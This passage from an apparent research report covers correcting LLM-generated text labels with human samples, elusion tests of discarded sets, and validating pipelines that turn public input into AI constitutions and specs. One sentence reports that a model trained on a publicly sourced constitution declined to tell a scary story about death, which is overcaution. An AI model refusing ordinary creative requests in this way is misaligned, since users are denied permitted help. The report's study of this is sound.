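The table shows the estimator's results for the three invented models from the previous section, which all had a kappa of 0.52. These results assume 1,000 human labels and a large collection with a true dismissive share of 5%.

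| Model | Margin with w = 1 | Margin with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Under-counter | ±1.1 points | ±1.1 points |
| Balanced | ±1.3 points | ±1.2 points |
| Over-counter | ±1.6 points | ±1.1 points |
| Human labels only | ±1.4 points | ±1.4 points |

Giving the over-counter's labels full weight makes the estimate less precise than ignoring them, but with the best weight they are as useful as the under-counter's. None of these models adds much, though. Combining 1,000 human labels with the under-counter's labels for the entire collection would give the same precision as about 1,400 human labels alone. A better model that found 45 of every 50 dismissive comments and wrongly labelled 5 others as dismissive would make 1,000 human labels as informative as about 4,750.

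#### Comparing groups

Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), applies the same idea to each text, so that researchers can compare groups or look for trends. Every text gets a corrected value:

corrected value = model's prediction + (human label − model's prediction) / chance of selection

The second part applies only to texts that people checked. Suppose they check a random tenth of the comments. If the model labelled a comment 0, for "not dismissive", and a person labels it 1, its corrected value is 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.1, or 10, because the comment also represents nine similar ones that nobody checked.

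Apart from chance error, this removes the invented age gap. The model missed 80 dismissive answers among the 1,000 young people. A random tenth should contain about eight of these, and each adds ten to the total, which raises the dismissive share from 12% back to 20%. Among the older people, the sample should contain about four of the 40 missed answers, which raises the share from 16% back to 20%. An actual sample might contain five or eleven of the young people's missed answers, which would give 17% or 23%.

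The method can also use the human labels to improve the model's predictions before correcting them. Texts can have different chances of being selected for human labelling, as long as the researchers know each chance and none is zero. This means they could check a larger share of the comments that look sarcastic. In tests on 18 social science tasks, the method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should.

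### Is correction worth it?

Baumann and colleagues tried 21 ways of using human labels. Mixing them with uncorrected model labels still produced false differences in 30 to 38% of cases. Correction with at least one of the two methods they tested brought this down to about 5%, the rate the significance test is supposed to allow. But correction missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture, by up to 60 percentage points.

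Using only the human labels worked surprisingly well. A sample of 100 showed a difference that did not exist about 10% of the time, but a sample that small also misses many real differences. With 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, the lowest average rate of any approach.

Correction did better in a newer test. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to label news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They then measured how far the estimated differences between groups were from those in the full set of human labels. Design-based supervised learning gave closer estimates than the human sample alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are stronger than any model Baumann and colleagues used, though Qwen3-32B was in both studies. Wang and Li also measured the size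 of the errors, while Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

On the protest reports, however, the uncorrected labels were the most accurate. Their typical error was 3.4 to 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 after correction and 5.2 for the 450 human labels alone. A correction based on a few hundred human labels adds noise, and when a model makes few systematic errors, that noise can add more error than the correction removes. Correction is still worth that risk for a plain count of dismissive comments, where there is good reason to expect a systematic error.

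Wang and Li also asked the models for probabilities instead of a single label. A comment given a 45% probability of being dismissive, for example, would add 0.45 to the count instead of 0. Using probabilities reduced the error after correction in every combination, by 3% to 21% with the simpler method.

### When the correction itself goes wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose 5% of comments are dismissive, but the coders recognise only 40 of every 50 and don't wrongly label any others as dismissive. Even a perfect correction will then give an estimate of 4%, and its margin of error won't account for the comments the coders missed.

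Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a partial remedy. Ordinary coders label the random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of it. The expert's labels are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In simulations, including one based on comments by Wikipedia editors, this method reduced the error by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, as long as the coders' labels were informative. The expert can focus on comments the coders disagreed about, but must also review some they agreed on, because coders can agree on a wrong label, for example when both miss a joke.

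Researchers have to choose the comments they check at random, with known chances of selection. They often check whichever comments they find interesting, or only those the model was least confident about. Checking only low-confidence labels would miss a sarcastic comment that the model confidently took literally. Thomas and colleagues point out that correction also can't stop someone from trying several models and publishing the corrected result they like best. They propose that researchers publish their whole procedure and then run it on the next suitable model released. In their tests, about three quarters of the false effects disappeared when they repeated the analysis with the next model.

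A sample also cannot represent comments that a filter has already removed. In the earlier example, the filter discarded 100 of 1,000 comments, including 60 of the 200 dismissive ones. Perfectly correcting the labels on the remaining 900 would give a dismissive share of 15.6%, although the true share was 20%. To correct for the filter as well, the human coders would have to draw their sample from the original 1,000.

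## How should a pipeline that brings public values into AI development be validated?

A value-elicitation pipeline asks people what they want of AI and turns their answers into a summary that developers can act on. AI companies sometimes use such a summary to write a constitution, which is a list of principles they train a model to follow, or to revise a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

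A single sentence in a model's constitution can affect its behaviour, so it matters which public suggestions are included. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that designs ways for the public to influence technology, trained an experimental model on a constitution drawn from public suggestions. One principle favoured "the response that is least scary". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that this model declined to tell a very scary story about death, while an otherwise identical model trained on Anthropic's own constitution told one.

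### Who removed statements, and why?

In the early exercises, people decided which statements to remove. In June 2023, about 1,000 Americans suggested and ranked priorities for making AI safe, and OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that the project's team removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and statements that nobody could act on, such as that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". After moderation, participants voted on 136 statements, 92 written by the team and 44 by the public.

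The person who wrote that statement was hardly dismissing AI. But the same rule would remove "this is all hype", because a developer can't act on that either. Some opposition to regulation did reach voters. They rejected a call to drop the rules and let AI "run wild", which came last of the 136. OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, met six participants and agreed that overreliance on AI needed better evaluation. But its written response named no specific change it would make as a result.

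For the exercise with Anthropic, 1,002 Americans contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* says that the Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated them, using criteria set beforehand. It removed spam, duplicates, and statements that were technically infeasible or concerned a product's capabilities instead of its values, which left 275. The moderators rewrote statements where they could, and many of the 852 removed were presumably duplicates. But if a participant wrote that no AI company should be trusted to set these rules, the moderators could reasonably have removed the comment as irrelevant because it didn't propose a rule for a chatbot.

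The surviving statements then had to win broad agreement. The voting platform, Polis, sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. The researchers scored each statement with a measure called group-aware consensus:

consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.72 and fall just short.

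The rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also keeps out any view that only one group holds, however accurately that view is labeled. A dismissive minority big enough to form its own group could still block other people's principles. If only 40% of that group agreed that AI shouldn't threaten humanity, the statement would score at most 0.4. Leaving dismissive people out of the sample could therefore change the constitution, even if none of their own suggestions would have been included.

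The screening questions may well have excluded some people, such as those who consider AI a passing fad. The researchers invited only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had also read news about it, because pilot participants without this screen submitted confused or spammy statements. The researchers expected little bias because a poll had found that 58% of Americans knew of ChatGPT, but knowing of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently discussed generative AI.

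The final constitution had 75 principles. The model trained on it did about as well as the comparison model in language and maths and showed less social bias. However, the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed the principles. They published their data from before and after processing, so outsiders should be able to examine what the moderators removed.

#### Models take over some of the screening

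Bhatia and Sukthankar (2024), in *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs*, tested whether a model could do the moderators' job. They used Mixtral, an openly available model that is now old, on 1,648 Polis comments about local and national policy, 583 of which human moderators had removed. With the simplest prompt, Mixtral rejected about 6% of the comments the moderators had kept but missed most of those they had removed, partly because it was poor at spotting duplicates.

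The researchers deliberately made the model lenient because a bad statement that gets through still faces a vote, while few people will ever see a good one that the model rejects. The 6% is mildly reassuring, although the study doesn't show whether sarcastic or hostile comments were over-represented in it.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI gave models a larger role in a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked chatbot answers to contentious prompts, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then tried two ways of turning their responses into changes to its Model Spec. In one, a model looked for disagreements between participants and the existing text, then proposed and tested changes. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them.

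In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would care about an indirect sign of suicidal intent that the automated method missed. This is a single example chosen by OpenAI, but sneers are also indirect, so the automated method may miss them too. OpenAI also pointed out that the human method would not scale to many more participants. It adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

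*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) turned the criteria from this survey into a public dataset. Language models removed criteria that ignored the instructions (such as "+1"), contradicted themselves, were unclear or too subjective, or had little to do with the prompt. About 15,000 criteria remained, but the article doesn't give the number removed. A hypothetical criterion such as "stop pretending you care" could be removed on several of these grounds, although its meaning is plain to anyone who dislikes chatbots' sympathetic tone.

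The researchers released a full version that keeps conflicting criteria and a core version with at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. They acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views and that cleaning by models can introduce the models' own quirks. They used both versions to score OpenAI's models.

Both versions also correctly predicted a crowd's ranking of new answers in about three quarters of comparisons. This is good evidence that four criteria can capture an average preference, but only weak evidence that they omit nothing important, because a minority's criteria have little influence on an average. OpenAI continues to use this kind of public input, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, lists collective alignment among the feedback methods the company is investing in.

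### What should a validation include?

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes how one company validated a language model's labels. Three people labelled 11 conversations, settled their differences, and then labelled 100 independently. Claude's labels agreed with theirs on 84% to 94% of these conversations, depending on the question. This is a sensible test of whether the definitions work, but 100 random texts would contain only about five examples of a view that 5% of people hold.

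Anthropic also found that many apparent errors in its sentiment labels came from a difference in definition. The classifier rated the emotional tone of the words rather than the writer's opinion of the subject, which suited the study. But anyone who used the same classifier to measure opinion about AI risk could count mockery written in a cheerful tone as approval.

A pipeline that has to detect dismissal and distrust needs more specific checks.

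| Check | What it guards against | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Give dismissal and distrust their own codes | Views without a label end up under "other" or "no concern" | Trying out the codebook on a few hundred comments |
| Read a random sample of the discarded set | The filter removes some views more often than others | About 400 comments |
| Add extra ironic and hostile comments to the test set | The test contains too few difficult cases to reveal a weakness | Finding and labelling several hundred comments |
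| Report recall for each view and group | High overall accuracy hides a view or group that the model often misses | About 60 comments for each combination |
| Compare several models and prompts | The result depends on one model's habits | Reading the comments on which they differ |
| Ask respondents whether the label fits | People and models misread a comment in the same way | One follow-up question |
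| Publish the prompts, exclusions and model versions | Outsiders can't repeat the analysis or see what it left out | Very little |

The first check should allow a comment to receive both codes. The Collective Intelligence Project's exercise with OpenAI shows the benefit of giving an unpopular view its own category. The exercise included a category for fears of overbearing regulation, which made it possible to see that this category ranked lowest of 15.

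Sixty comments per combination is a practical minimum. If a model finds 80% of 60 dismissive comments, the margin of error on its recall is about ten percentage points. If 5% of comments are dismissive, researchers would have to label about 1,200 random comments to find those 60, and another 1,200 for each age group or country they wanted to compare.

Over-sampling difficult comments saves much of that work. Researchers can look for them in threads that mock AI, among very short survey answers, or on forums where people tag their sarcasm. If a model selects the comments, it will tend to miss jokes it misreads, so people should select some too. Researchers must then give the extra comments less weight in any overall percentage, using the corrections described in the previous section.

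Asking respondents is the only check on this list that consults the person who knows what the comment meant. OpenAI admits that it did not take its final proposals back to participants, though it probably could have, since 685 of them returned for the later ranking study that Hitzig and colleagues describe. The question should offer several labels, because people tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests. Some respondents will also play down a sneer when asked about it politely, and those who return may be more cooperative than those who don't. This check is usually impossible for old forum comments.

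### How to audit a discarded set

Lawyers have a well-developed method for checking what a filter missed. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, from the law firm Hunton, describes the elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents that the search excluded. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

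The elusion test began as a check on software that predicts relevance, but it works for any filter. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* discusses *City of Rockford*, a 2018 case in which the parties had agreed on a simple keyword search. The court still required an elusion test and found the burden reasonable.

In a later dispute over portable neck fans, reviewers sampled 2,397 of the discarded documents, known as the null set, and found two relevant ones, according to the ruling on FindLaw. Sidley, another law firm, explains that the null set included both documents that matched no search term and documents that a reviewer had read and judged irrelevant. The test therefore covered human decisions as well as the software's. The null set apparently held 590,706 documents, so the best estimate is that about 490 relevant ones remained in it. With only two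 finds, the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 1,800.

The same calculation works for opinions. Suppose a filter discards 10,000 comments, and people read a random 400 of them and find 40 dismissive ones. The elusion rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about three points, so the discarded set holds roughly 700 to 1,300 dismissive comments. If people instead read 300 and find none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 divided by the sample size, which here is 1%, or 100 comments.

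A filter that removes every view at the same rate leaves the dismissive share unchanged, so the audit has to count other opinions as well as dismissive ones. In the next table, two hypothetical filters each discard 10,000 comments and keep 5,000. Of the kept comments, 1,000 are dismissive and 4,000 express other views about AI risk, so the measured dismissive share is 20% in both cases.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
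|---|---|---|
| Dismissive comments in a sample of 400 removals | 40 | 40 |
| Other opinions about AI risk in the sample | 20 | 160 |
| Off-topic comments in the sample | 340 | 200 |
| Estimated share of all dismissive comments that the filter kept | 50% | 50% |
| Estimated share of all other opinions that the filter kept | 89% | 50% |
| Estimated dismissive share before filtering | 31% | 20% |

These estimates assume that the kept comments are labelled correctly. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. If only 800 of the 1,000 kept comments labelled dismissive really were, the pipeline would have found 800 of at least 1,800 dismissive comments, a recall of at most 44%. Checking a sample of the kept comments as well would correct for this error.

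Elusion tests are popular with lawyers partly because relevant documents can be so rare that a random sample of the whole collection would contain hardly any, as ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* explains. But when the discarded set is huge, even a tiny rate of missed documents can mean that many are missed. The Reddit study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues reduced about 5.5 million entries to 122,191 quotations. If a sample of 300 discarded entries contained no relevant opinions, the study could still have missed up to about 54,000, nearly half as many as it kept. Lowering that limit to about 5,400 would take a sample of 3,000 with no relevant opinions.

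### Why several models can't replace a human reader

Running more models is much cheaper than hiring more readers, and it shows how much a result depends on the choice of model. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule on which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. Each model's labels for support or opposition matched a human-labelled test set about 93% to 96% of the time.

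The models agreed much less about what people were arguing. When they described each comment's main argument in their own words, all four gave the same argument for only 1.4% of the comments, and they gave three or four different ones for 78%. A fixed list of 17 categories raised full agreement to 30%, but accuracy on those categories still ranged from 41% to 70% across the models. A model could score 95% on stance and still confuse someone who opposes an AI safety law because they think the danger is imaginary with someone who opposes it because they think the companies wrote it.

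Najera and colleagues then had one person and the four models independently label 40 comments, selected to include many on which the models differed. Next, each model saw the other models' labels, and the person saw all the models' labels from both rounds. The person changed 21 of the 40 labels. Twelve changes moved towards an argument that a model had identified in the first round, and nine introduced an argument that no model had identified in that round.

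In at least one case, the models' influence improved a human annotator's label. The annotator had described a comment as being about the health of poorer people, but a model quoted a passage showing that this was too narrow. The new label referred to the health of the whole population, which no model had suggested.

Llama introduced 12 new arguments when it revised its labels, more than the person did, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini introduced none. The researchers stress that these counts don't measure the quality of the arguments. Some of the differences may also come from the format, because the models usually answered in two or three words and the person in short sentences, and the researchers used software to match labels by meaning. Only one person annotated, and another might have made fewer changes.

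People can still use disagreement between models to find difficult comments. But models can agree on a mistake, so people also need to read a random sample of the comments on which the models agree.

### The direct test that nobody has published

The most informative study would have people code every comment in a collection about AI risk, then run the same comments through a typical pipeline with a relevance filter. For each comment that people coded as dismissive or cynical, the researchers could record whether the filter removed it or, if not, whether the model labeled it neutral, gave it the wrong view, or labeled it correctly. Doing the same for worried comments would show whether the pipeline removes or mislabels one group more often than the other.

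Human coders have to code the texts before the model does, or at least without seeing its output. At least three people should code each comment, with the article or thread it replied to, and the researchers should keep the coders' disagreements instead of forcing a single answer. Some of the texts should be new survey answers from people who also answered a fixed question about how serious they consider AI risk. Their answers to that question would give the researchers a reference that doesn't depend on anyone recognising a joke. New texts also avoid the problem that old comments, and other people's reactions to them, may be in the model's training data.

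Validation should report results separately for sarcastic and literal comments within each view. If the pipeline loses sarcastic worried comments as often as sarcastic dismissive ones, the problem is sarcasm, and dismissive views are underrepresented only to the extent that dismissive people are sarcastic more often. If it also loses literal dismissive comments, the cause is more likely to be the filter's definition of relevance or the codebook.

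The researchers would need about 200 comments of each type to reliably distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 90%. If 10% of comments are dismissive and 30% of those are sarcastic, a random sample would need nearly 7,000 comments to include 200 sarcastic dismissals.

That is affordable, since three coders spending one minute per comment would need about 350 hours in total, or $8,750 at an assumed $25 an hour. At the September 2026 prices quoted in the first section, even the most expensive model would label the whole collection once for about $55. Routine validation costs less than the three coders, because one person can read 400 discarded comments in about seven hours. Speed is more likely to be the main obstacle for a company, because human checks can delay a project by weeks and a new model may be available by the time they are finished.

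### Should developers give dismissive views any weight?

A developer might reasonably ask why people who think AI risk is imaginary should influence how to address it. The number of people who laugh at a danger doesn't affect how serious it is. A company would be irresponsible to relax its safety tests because 30% of commenters found them silly.

This is a good reason not to treat a poll as a risk assessment, but it doesn't justify leaving dismissive people out of the count. Developers can measure a view accurately and then decide not to follow it. OpenAI, for example, set aside some of its participants' preferences after an internal review that also considered harms the survey could not capture, such as large-scale political manipulation. Others can criticise that decision, but nobody has to defend leaving out the same preference if a filter removes it at the start.

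Many dismissive comments also combine a claim about the world with a wish about how AI should behave. For example, a commenter might write, "It's autocomplete, so stop lecturing me about the apocalypse." Developers can consider this clear request about a chatbot's manner without accepting the claim that it's autocomplete, which is poor evidence about extinction.

An outside organisation should decide how to label complaints that express distrust of AI companies and which of them to remove, because a company has an interest in how such complaints are counted. The Anthropic exercise partly met this standard, since the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements on its own, but Anthropic had helped to choose the criteria.
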